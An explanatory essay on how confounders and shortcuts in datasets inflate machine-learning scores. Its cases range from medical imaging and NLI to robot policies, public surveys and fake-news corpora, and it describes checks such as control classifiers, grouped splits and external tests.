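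In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) measured how well neural networks can detect patient and hospital variables in X-rays. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from hospital databases, 3% of them showing a fracture, and trained models on three-quarters of the images to predict fractures and 19 other facts about the patients and the hospital's procedures. The models predicted all 20 better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for which scanner model was used, 0.79 for whether the order was a priority and 0.78 for fracture.

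The team then kept the same fracture model and changed which images they tested it on. They used all 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without, making the two groups more and more alike.

| How the team chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar ages and sexes | 0.76 |
| Similar patients, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
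| Similar patients and similar hospital procedures, including the scanner | 0.52 |

The last interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have done no better than chance. A model given only the hospital's procedures scored 0.89, higher than the model given the images.

A model does not necessarily rely on such clues when they are present. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the exercise on another team's hip-fracture model, which scored 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched images. They had fewer characteristics to match on, so the check was less strict, but a score of 0.99 leaves little doubt that the model could detect fractures.

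Confounding can also arise when a dataset combines images from different hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York with a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In total, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images were labelled as pneumonia, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images but only 20% of the others. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would place a random pneumonia image above a random other image 73% of the time and tie them 25% of the time, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on their test images.

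The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which a separate network could do for more than 99.9% of images. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the pneumonia network scored 0.815, but this figure is imprecise (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

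To test the explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on its own test images. When one source had about ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher on its own test images but not on Indiana's.

Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may come from the labels. Each source used different software to extract them from radiologists' reports, and Mount Sinai's was trained on only 405 hand-labelled reports. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* that AI now matches or beats radiologists on various chest conditions, but they still list poor generalisation across institutions as a problem.

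### Classes taken from different sources

Zech and colleagues' two main sources each included patients with and without pneumonia. But when the COVID-19 pandemic began, many researchers took all their COVID images from one source and all their other images from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. Its 408 COVID images came from an online repository of pictures taken from journal articles and websites, and its 112,120 other images came from the NIH collection. Models trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

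The team looked for the cause by editing images. Radiographers place a letter on an X-ray to mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of the letter differed between the two sources. Swapping the letters in one pair of images raised the model's estimated odds of COVID for the healthy patient about a millionfold. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID images, raised the odds about 700-fold. Simpler models lost as much performance in Spain as the complex ones. The loss also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID in it.

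Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, although one research team had published all the images and they came from a single region. The COVID and non-COVID images still came from two separate repositories, which covered different periods and partly different hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues add that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex at hospitals that were not in the training data. If men were more likely than women to have COVID in both the training and test data, a model could use sex to predict COVID and still pass the test.

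In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed models for detecting COVID and predicting its course. They found 2,212 studies, examined in detail the 61 documented well enough, and judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Sixteen of the 61 used a collection of pneumonia images from children aged one to five as the comparison group for adults with COVID, so a model could score well by telling children from adults.

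Roberts and colleagues also describe "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and release under a new name. The makers of one such dataset had not noticed that one of its components already contained another. Researchers who use a Frankenstein dataset may train and test on the same images while believing they come from separate sources. In one of the 61 studies, the supposedly independent test collection included the images the team had trained on.

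*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four COVID image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them only in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, and not in the three curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as the side letters, because the study checked only sharpness and contrast.

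### Processing before release

A dataset that is sound for its original purpose can be misleading when reused for another. An MRI scanner measures a signal at many spatial frequencies, from low ones that capture broad shapes to high ones that capture fine detail, and software turns those measurements into a picture. Taking every measurement is slow, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the picture from a fraction of them. Training these algorithms requires complete raw measurements, which few public databases contain. Many more databases hold finished pictures, released for tasks such as outlining tissue. Researchers often download those pictures, run the calculation backwards and treat the result as raw data. They then delete some of it and test how well the algorithm restores the picture.

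Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* why this gives results that are too good. Many commercial scanners add a border of zeros around the real measurements to produce a larger picture. When a researcher calculates measurements back from that picture, the real ones sit in the middle, surrounded by artificial values. Standard ways of deleting data keep more of the middle than of the edges. If the scanner doubled the size with zeros, a test reported as keeping 17% of the measurements keeps 24% or 38% of the real ones, depending on how strongly it favours the middle, so the algorithm's task is easier than reported.

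The team took raw knee scans and prepared one version with the added zeros and one without, then trained three well-known kinds of algorithm on each. The added zeros lowered the measured error by 26% to 42%, although the algorithms themselves were no better. Compressing the pictures as JPEG files had a similar effect. In one example, compression at the default setting lowered a neural network's error by 30%, while the reconstructed pictures looked the same to the eye. The problem did not show up in the error measure because each reconstruction was compared with a reference picture that had gone through the same processing. Algorithms trained on processed data produced worse pictures from unprocessed measurements, which are what a hospital scanner would supply.

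The result misleads in the same way as a shortcut, even though there is no label to predict, because the score holds only for files with the same hidden processing history. Three years later, Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, still counted this among the reasons AI for faster MRI often fails to reach clinics. They derived an upper bound on the reconstruction error for different measurement patterns, as a step towards analysing such cases without relying on simulation.

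### People who write the examples

Researchers create some datasets by paying people to write the examples. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or cannot be true. To build the Stanford collection, SNLI, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence of each kind. Because each caption appears with all three labels, only the workers' sentences can reveal the label on their own.

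Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test examples, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34%. On MultiNLI, a second collection with more varied text, the classifier was right for about 53%, and the most common label for 35%.

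The workers' habits explain this. The quickest way to contradict a caption is to negate it, so "nobody" and "no" point to a contradiction. To write something that must be true, workers made the caption vaguer, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. "Cat" came to predict contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which used a caption about two dogs running through a field and gave sample answers about animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch.

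Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into easy ones, which the classifier had got right without the caption, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models was right on 86.5% of all the SNLI examples, 93.4% of the easy ones and 72.7% of the hard ones. It did far better than guessing on the hard examples, so it had learned something about inference, but its overall score overstated how much.

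Using language models instead of crowd workers to write the examples made the confounding worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI workers' instructions to three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was right on 86% to 96% of the examples the models wrote, compared with 72% of the human ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about people doing something else. Proebsting and Poliak still agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, and with 92.7% of the human ones. Checking that each label is correct therefore does not find this kind of problem, because every label can be correct while the wording of the second sentence still predicts it.

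The old collection remains in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the strongest signs of a contradiction for a model given half of the input.

### Pooling small collections

Pooling many collections should make each one's peculiarities matter less if the collections overlap. But if each collection has its own setting and its own tasks, a model can infer the task from the setting.

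Robotics researchers face this problem because robot demonstrations are expensive to record. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, combines more than a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Developers use it to train general-purpose robot policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such policies in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel". All three picked up a can of Coke instead. The spoon task came from one of the pooled collections and the Coke task from another.

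Their analysis shows how strong the link between setting and task can be. Suppose two collections of equal size have no camera viewpoints and no tasks in common, and that within each collection any viewpoint can go with any task. Entropy, measured in bits, describes how varied something is. It is 0 if there is only one possibility and 2 if there are four equally common ones. Let C be the entropies of the viewpoints and of the tasks in both collections, added together. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the link between viewpoint and task in the pooled data is

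4 / (C + 4).

With one viewpoint and one task in each collection, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy can infer the task from the camera angle and ignore the instruction. With four viewpoints and four tasks in each, C is 8 and the link falls to one-third. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind changes neither C nor the link.

Xing and colleagues confirmed this on a real robot arm. They filmed one task from one camera position and a second task from another, then used the recordings to fine-tune π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. When they asked for the second task from the first camera position, the arm tended to do the first task. It succeeded in only 20% of attempts at such new combinations. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the arm succeeded in 75%.

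More variety can also make matters worse. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints in a simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate on new combinations fell to zero. They have not identified which shortcuts policies learn from the full Open X-Embodiment collection, where thousands of features vary at once.

### Who is recorded at all

Large health cohorts such as UK Biobank consist of people who agreed to take part, and they may differ from those who declined. Suppose half the adults in a city work days and half work nights, and 20% of each group have heart disease, so night work is unrelated to the disease. A health study invites everyone. Day workers with heart disease are half as likely to join as healthy day workers. Few night workers have time to join, and those with heart disease are as likely to do so as those without. About 11% of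 the day workers in the study will then have heart disease, compared with 20% of the night workers, so the data will show a link between night work and heart disease that does not exist in the city.

| | Number in the city | Share who join | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day workers, healthy | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Day workers, heart disease | 10,000 | 5% | 500 |
| Night workers, healthy | 40,000 | 4% | 1,600 |
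| Night workers, heart disease | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |

In the study, 11% of day workers and 20% of night workers have heart disease. Night work seems to nearly double the risk, and a model that predicts heart disease from the study's records will use night work as a sign of illness. Overall, 14% of participants have the disease, compared with 20% of people in the city.

If illness had also halved the share of night workers who joined, the study would have found heart disease in 11% of each group. It would have underestimated how common heart disease is, but it would not have shown a false link. A false link appears when illness affects one group's willingness to join more than the other's. Nobody can tell from the study's records whether that happened, because they contain nothing about the people who didn't join.

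Volunteering is one of several ways that people are selected into a dataset. The Brazilian collection PAD-UFES 20 contains 2,298 records of skin lesions from a university programme that provides dermatological care. *The Social Construction of Categorical Data* (Willem, Wollek and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the patients have central European ancestry and light skin, and that many are poor and work outdoors in strong sun. Skin cancer is common among them, which makes the collection useful for training a classifier, but a model trained on it may perform worse on other people. Publication also affects which cases enter a dataset. Roberts and colleagues expect the COVID images taken from journal articles to show unusually severe or interesting cases, although a diagnostic tool would be most useful early in the disease.

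### Mining a public survey

Even a well-designed dataset can produce misleading results because of how people search it. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines a new group of about 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the data. The latest round has more than 700 variables, or about 245,000 possible pairs. If none of these pairs were related, about 12,000 would still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

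Many of the variables are related through age, income and general health, which is a greater danger than chance associations. NHANES examines each participant once, so it is often unclear from the data which of two things came first. One paper using the survey links poor dental health to depression. Depression may lead people to neglect their teeth, bad teeth may make people depressed, or poverty may cause both.

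Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found 341 published over about ten years. The average was four a year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. They suspect that paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, are using AI to produce some of them. The increase is consistent with this but does not prove that any particular paper was produced that way.

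Twenty-eight of the papers each reported a different study of depression. When Suchak and colleagues adjusted the p-values for the 28 tests, only 13 of the links remained significant. Two of the 28 concerned physical activity, and only one of those remained significant. The true number is probably lower than 13, because the adjustment could not count tests that researchers ran and never published. The adjustment also deals only with chance, so the link with dental health, which passed it easily, is as open to confounding as before.

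Many papers also used only some of the survey years without explaining why. A researcher who can choose the years can try different ranges until a link appears. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years available. Two of the 14 examined its link with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020.

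*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and condition as at least one other paper. Twelve appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In 2025, one journal's editors responded with *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*, where they mention similar worries about rushed genetic studies that use UK Biobank.

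### What people who reuse data usually cannot find out

Often only the people who made a dataset know why its records were included. Of the 32 COVID studies in Roberts and colleagues' review that used public images, 27 gave no firm basis for judging whether the diagnoses were right, because the researchers had accepted the labels that came with the files. Many of the repositories let anyone upload an image and label it COVID. Some public collections did not include patients' ages or sexes, so even researchers who recognised the risk of confounding could not have matched patients with and without COVID on those characteristics.

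Willem and colleagues interviewed the makers of PAD-UFES 20 about how they had collected the data and why they had published each column. They also trained a model with and without each column to measure its effect. The effects varied between lesion types with no clear pattern, though the interviews explained some of them. The researchers concluded that what a column means depends on how the dataset's makers defined it and where they worked.

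Official racial categories in Brazil refer mainly to a person's appearance, those in the United States give more weight to descent, and the German census does not record race at all. The same person could therefore be recorded differently in each country, and a column headed "race" would not show which rule was used. In PAD-UFES 20, the column for a parent's country of origin includes Pomerania, a region split between Poland and Germany, because many patients describe themselves as Pomeranian.

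Dataset descriptions can also pick up errors as they pass from one team to the next. In Willem and colleagues' list of columns, the entry for whether a patient has piped water repeats the description of the family's history of cancer. Their summary of the diagnoses lists moles as malignant and squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, as benign. A dermatologist would notice both mistakes at once, but a programmer who sorted the labels by that summary would train a model to classify moles as malignant.

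## Testing a dataset that someone else collected

Several checks can reveal shortcuts in a downloaded dataset, even without help from the people who made it. It makes sense to start with the easiest, since a bad result can make the others unnecessary.

| Check, in order | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Read where the records came from | The classes came from different places | Anything nobody wrote down |
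| Train control classifiers on information that should be useless | Something irrelevant separates the classes | That no other shortcut exists |
| Remove duplicates and split by person, source or date | How much of the score depends on repeated material | Shortcuts that a whole class shares |
| Test on cases matched for the suspected confounder | Whether the model works when the confounder is no help | Confounders that nobody suspected or recorded |
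| Test on data gathered by others | Whether the score carries over to one other place | Shortcuts that both datasets contain |

### What sorted the records?

The researcher needs to know how records came to be in each class. For a collection of scans, they need to find out which hospitals supplied the diseased and healthy cases, which machines made the scans and in which years, and what information the labellers had. Any of these that differs between the classes could give a model a shortcut.

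Some datasets come with no record of how they were collected. Alexander Gibson was looking for medical datasets for his doctorate when he found many on Kaggle, a website where people share data and compete to model them. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that he "kept looking, and kept looking" for their origins "and there was no information at all". Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Even so, 125 published studies had built prediction models on them, and three of the models showed signs of use in clinics. QUT (2026), Gibson's university, reports that journals have retracted seven articles that used the datasets.

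A good test score cannot make up for not knowing where a dataset came from. If someone had invented the patients, a model could still predict their strokes very well on a random split. Gibson and colleagues say that nobody can verify the data, though they do not claim that it was invented, and they advise against using either dataset for research or patient care.

If a dataset comes with a description, a reader can sometimes predict the shortcut from it. The description of Nickparvar, the most widely used public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans, lists three older collections as sources. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* that Nickparvar's scans without tumours come from one source and its scans with tumours from others. The COVID-19 collections had the same flaw.

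### Control classifiers

A control classifier is a simple model that learns to predict the real label from information that should be useless, such as the size of a file, its position in a list or half of a question. If both classes went through the same process, it should do no better than guessing, with an AUC near 0.5. A much higher score means that whatever sorted the records also affected that information.

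This resembles a placebo test, except that the researcher replaces the input instead of the outcome. Another version keeps the input and replaces the label with one that the input should not predict. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a neural network that used knee X-rays to predict, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoided refried beans.

Vangala and colleagues gave a control classifier only the file properties of each image in the Nickparvar dataset, such as its size, dimensions and compression settings. The classifier separated scans with tumours from scans without them at a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 0.959. Two popular neural networks that were given the images scored 0.965 and 0.967, and the best of nine networks scored 0.989. Some of these networks may well recognise tumours, but we cannot tell from their benchmark scores which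 ones do and which recognise the source of the scans.

The networks could not have read the file properties, because they received only pixels resized to a standard grid. But processing also leaves traces in the pixels. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that image models became more sensitive to such traces when the processing was correlated with particular classes in the training data.

The control has to be trained on the dataset in question, because a general-purpose model may not have learned the patterns specific to it. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) tried this with benchmarks of questions about images and videos. Before this training, a language model given only the text scored about as well on multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), a benchmark designed to require vision. Training it on the text of each benchmark added 13.6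 points on the VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar. VSI-Bench had patterns in its wording that the model could not exploit before training.

Details of how researchers built a benchmark can also reveal the labels. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) examined conversations labelled harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier given only construction details, such as each conversation's source and template, scored 0.995 out of 1, and one that counted words and word pairs scored above 0.92. The researchers then built a cleaner benchmark from matched conversations.

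Researchers should decide beforehand what score will make them stop, because after seeing 0.62 it is easy to find reasons for a limit of 0.65. The limit also has to suit the number of records. If a control has nothing to go on, the standard error of its AUC with n₁ test cases in one class and n₀ in the other is about

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)).

With 15 diseased and 250 healthy cases, the standard error of the AUC at chance level is 0.077, so a harmless control would exceed 0.60 about one time in ten. With 165 cases of each, the standard error is 0.032, and a harmless control would almost never exceed 0.60.

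A modest control score does not prove that a model uses the right evidence. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (Shao, 2026) suggests also swapping the evidence between test questions to see whether the answers change. In an artificial benchmark built to make this point, background details predicted the answers only moderately well (0.643), yet swapping the evidence had no effect.

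Researchers can check an image dataset for shortcuts by covering the part of each image that should matter. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested networks trained to distinguish three types of brain tumour. The networks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.93 with the tumour hidden, but 0.36 to 0.48 when only the tumour was visible, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. The networks had never trained on masked images, which may explain part of the drop, and the surroundings can legitimately show where a tumour is. Covering can also miss a shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, the method gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, where a model could be using the right region for the wrong reason.

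### Six mammography datasets

Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, were preparing to compare quantum and classical models on breast images when their control classifiers showed that the comparison would be meaningless. They then tested six public datasets. After the first failure, they committed in writing to stop and investigate if a control reached an AUC above 0.60. The texture control used four measurements of sharpness and contrast. The researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on this kind of check, but they released their tables and most of their code.

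| Dataset | Information the control had | AUC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | Image dimensions | 1.000 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Image dimensions | 0.979 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive, resized | Texture | 0.847 | Fail |
| CMMD, whole | Texture | 0.628 | Fail |
| CMMD, whole | Sub-collection | 0.775 | Fail |
| CMMD, first sub-collection | Image dimensions | 0.500 | Pass |
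| CMMD, first sub-collection | Texture | 0.581 | Pass |
| CMMD, first sub-collection | Patient's serial number | 0.993 | Fail |
| CBIS-DDSM | Image dimensions | 0.654 | Fail |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | Image dimensions | 0.573 | Pass |
| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 | Pass |
| M-SYNTH (simulated) | Whole-image measurements | 0.507 | Pass |

KAU-BCMD, from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, sorts images by how suspicious radiologists found them. In the local copy, the 1,865 unsuspicious images came in three sizes, and none of the 126 suspicious ones had any of those sizes. Both classes showed whole breasts, so somebody most likely exported or cropped the two classes separately. The public archive scored slightly below 1 because four images from one patient were 1,282 pixels wide, between the usual 1,267 of suspicious images and the 1,284 of some unsuspicious ones. Looking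 up the exact size would have classified every image correctly.

Developers usually resize all images to a common format before training, so a model can't learn from their original dimensions. In the public archive, texture alone still gave a score of 0.847 after resizing. Toufah and colleagues think resizing cannot remove the differences between two sets of files that were processed differently, because it doesn't restore lost detail or eliminate traces of compression.

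The Chinese Mammography Database, CMMD, failed for a different reason. Its first part contains 544 benign and 563 malignant breasts, and its second contains 12 benign and 753 malignant. A classifier that only ranks breasts in the second part above those in the first puts a random malignant breast above a random benign one in 0.572 × 0.978 = 56% of pairs and ties them in 43%, so its AUC is 0.56 + 0.43/2 = 0.775.

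The team therefore kept only the first part, where the classes are nearly equal. All the images have the same dimensions, so the control based on dimensions could only score 0.500. Texture scored 0.581, which was below the limit, but with 331 test breasts, a control unrelated to the diagnosis would score that high only about one time in 200. Texture probably carried some information about the diagnosis, and the team suspects that it reflects breast density.

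They used the first part as their working dataset until they tested the number in each patient's identifier as a predictor, which gave an AUC of 0.993. The list has long runs of the same diagnosis. Across ten equal parts of the list, in order, the shares of malignant breasts are 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%. Ranking the breasts only by which tenth they belong to would give an AUC of about 0.94.

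A model given only pixels does not have the serial numbers. But if the numbers follow the scan dates, and the machine or its settings changed over time, the images could contain the same information. The researchers did not test this or measure how much any of the shortcuts would raise a real model's score.

A dataset can therefore pass its controls and still contain a shortcut, because controls find only the shortcuts that somebody thought to look for. A simple classifier may also miss a pattern that a large neural network would find. The team ran only one control on INbreast and VinDr-Mammo, and both passed. The first part of CMMD had passed two before the serial number revealed its shortcut.

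A failed test can also be ambiguous. CBIS-DDSM consists of scanned film cropped to the breast, so an image's dimensions may partly reflect breast size and are not clearly irrelevant to the diagnosis. Its failure also depends on averaging over 20 splits, which the researchers decided to do after seeing the results. On the official splits, its two parts scored 0.588 and 0.563, both below the limit. In CMMD, the patient's age predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.683, but the researchers did not count that as a failure because cancer becomes more common with age. Even so, a model that scores no higher than 0.683 has not been shown to use the image.

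### Duplicates and repeated people

A random split can put copies of one image in both the training and test sets, so the next step is to look for them. Comparing files byte by byte finds exact copies. Finding resized or compressed copies requires a measure of similarity, and a poor measure also flags images that aren't copies. A standard method, which reduces each image to a short code and compares the codes, flagged 93% of test images in a chest X-ray collection where Vangala and colleagues found no duplicates. This happened because the method gives all chest X-rays similar codes. Comparing the pixels of each pair more closely flagged none.

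With the better method, 460 of Nickparvar's 1,600 test images (29%) had a near-copy in the training set. Removing them raised the scores of the nine networks by an average of 0.9 points. The link between source and diagnosis remained, however, so this result does not show that the benchmark was sound. Sabrigiriraj and Manoharan (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, also found that duplicates did little harm in a dataset of diseased coconut trees. Fifty groups of repeated pictures had members on both sides of a random split, and keeping each group together made only a small difference to the scores.

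Different pictures of one person can also end up on both sides of the split, and a search for duplicates will not find them. A grouped split prevents this by putting all of a person's records on the same side. Li and Oluwadare tested this on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Four networks had a balanced accuracy of 92% to 95% when the split kept patients together, and 97% to 98% when it did not. The difference of 3 to 5 points is large relative to the error, which for one network fell from 6.1% to 1.8% when patients were not kept together.

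The researchers could not tell whether the networks recognised individual patients or something that a patient's scans share, such as the scanner. Their grouping also relied on the dataset's identifiers. Eighteen sets of identifiers differed only in a final letter, and nobody could confirm that the identifiers in each set belonged to different people.

Other studies have found much larger effects. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work in which splitting individual brain slices at random inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55%. The same problem arises in collections of eye photographs when a patient's left eye is in the training set and the right eye is in the test set.

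Some records can't be grouped by person and have to be grouped by similarity instead. *Refnd* (2026) studied predictions about peptides, short chains of amino acids, many of which closely resemble one another. Under a random split, the correlation between predictions and true values was 0.065 higher for a neural network than for a simple linear model. A split that separated similar sequences reduced the advantage to 0.022, and under a stricter split the linear model was slightly better. The random split therefore favoured the model that benefited more from near-copies in the training data.

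The information needed for a grouped split may not exist. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a popular archive of time series, classifies each dataset's split as leaking, clean or unknown. The "unknown" category is useful because a split that nobody could check should not count as clean.

### Matched cases and outside data

If the earlier checks point to a particular confounder, the researcher can build a test set in which that confounder does not predict the diagnosis. In the invented dataset from two hospitals, each hospital supplied only 500 test scans of its rarer class, diseased or healthy, so the researcher would keep 500 diseased and 500 healthy scans from each. The rule that relies on the scanner's mark then falls from 90% accuracy to 50%, while the rule that relies on the visible sign stays at 80%.

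This test uses only a fifth of the scans and removes only the influence of the hospital. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the hospital, because matched patients may be harder to tell apart for medical reasons. Matching also requires the groups to overlap on the matched variable. In the local copy of KAU-BCMD, the smallest unsuspicious images had nearly twice as many pixels as the suspicious ones, so the subset that Toufah and colleagues tried to match by resolution still gave an AUC of 1.000.

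The last check is to test the model on data that other people collected. Those data must not overlap with the training data, but they sometimes do. Researchers have trained brain-tumour models on the Nickparvar dataset and then reported results on a second collection, SARTAJ, as external evidence. But SARTAJ is one of Nickparvar's three listed sources, and Vangala and colleagues found 83% of its images in Nickparvar. Removing those left 559 of 3,264 images for a real external test. *Dataset Collections* (2026) also found widespread reuse among public collections of 3D medical images, and published about 526,000 image codes for checking overlap.

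One good result on outside data does not show that a model will perform well everywhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that performance will vary because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. The outside data may also contain the same shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warned about COVID-19 models. A bad result is easier to interpret, though it does not identify the cause.

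### Fake and real news

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran most of these checks on the "Fake and Real News" corpus, on which models routinely score above 98%. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. This description alone is reason to suspect confounding, because no publisher supplied both kinds of article. A model that recognises Reuters's style can sort the articles without assessing whether they are true.

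Verma's scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the model flags. A perfect model scores 1. A control classifier given only the "subject" field scored 1.000, because every genuine article has one of two subjects and every fake article has one of six others.

Verma then removed the subject, every mention of Reuters (which appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles) and 6,251 duplicates, which had put copies of 19% of the test articles in the training set. The score of a simple model based on word counts fell by only 1.2 points, from 0.994 to 0.981. The remaining score can't be explained by a short list of words, because the model still scored 0.926 after the 1,000 most informative words were deleted. Reuters articles used "said" and the names of weekdays, while the others used phrases such as "featured image", so the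 overall writing style revealed the source.

When Verma split the data by topic, training on some subjects and testing on others, the best simple model's score fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Part of the drop came from the lower share of fakes, which made up 46% of the original test set but only 12% of the new one. The model wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine articles, up from under 1%. Because genuine articles outnumbered fakes by more than seven to one, these mistakes made up 30% of everything it flagged. When Verma restored the original mix, the score was 0.943, so the change of topic itself lowered it by about 5 points. Splitting by date barely lowered the score, probably because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

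DistilBERT, a small language model but still much larger and more complex than one that counts words, did worse on new topics. It scored 0.999 on the random split, but on the new topics it labelled nearly everything fake and scored 0.259, or 0.689 with the original mix restored. It scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics, so a developer would have had no warning. All five training runs gave similar results.

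Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. The simple models had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.56, and DistilBERT had an AUC of 0.57. No model was as accurate as calling every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time. Some of the failure may come from the difference in length, since LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415. Even so, nothing in the results suggests that the models had learned to judge truth. They could not have learned to do so from the training data, because judging by publisher and judging by truth gave the same answer for every article.

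### What documentation can and cannot do

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if datasets came with a full account of their origins. Datasheets are the best-known attempt to provide one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Gebru and colleagues modelled them on the data sheets for electronic components. A datasheet describes why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected, processed and labelled the records, which uses suit it, and who maintains it.

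A completed datasheet would have answered most of Gibson's questions, but the parts that matter for confounding are often blank. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that 92% of the datasets it studied described their records, but only 19% stated when the data were collected and 8% gave information about who collected them. No more than 12% of the datasets on any one repository mentioned possible biases. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found that 43% of competition tasks lacked information on the scanner or other device, and 49% lacked the rules for choosing cases. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) attributes such gaps partly to organisations lacking incentives to fill in the forms.

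Even a complete datasheet contains only what its makers know. CMMD's makers had described its two parts, but only a calculation showed that the parts alone gave an AUC of 0.775, and only a control classifier showed how much the serial numbers revealed. Documentation also does not help people who do not read it, such as those who used SARTAJ to test models trained on Nickparvar.

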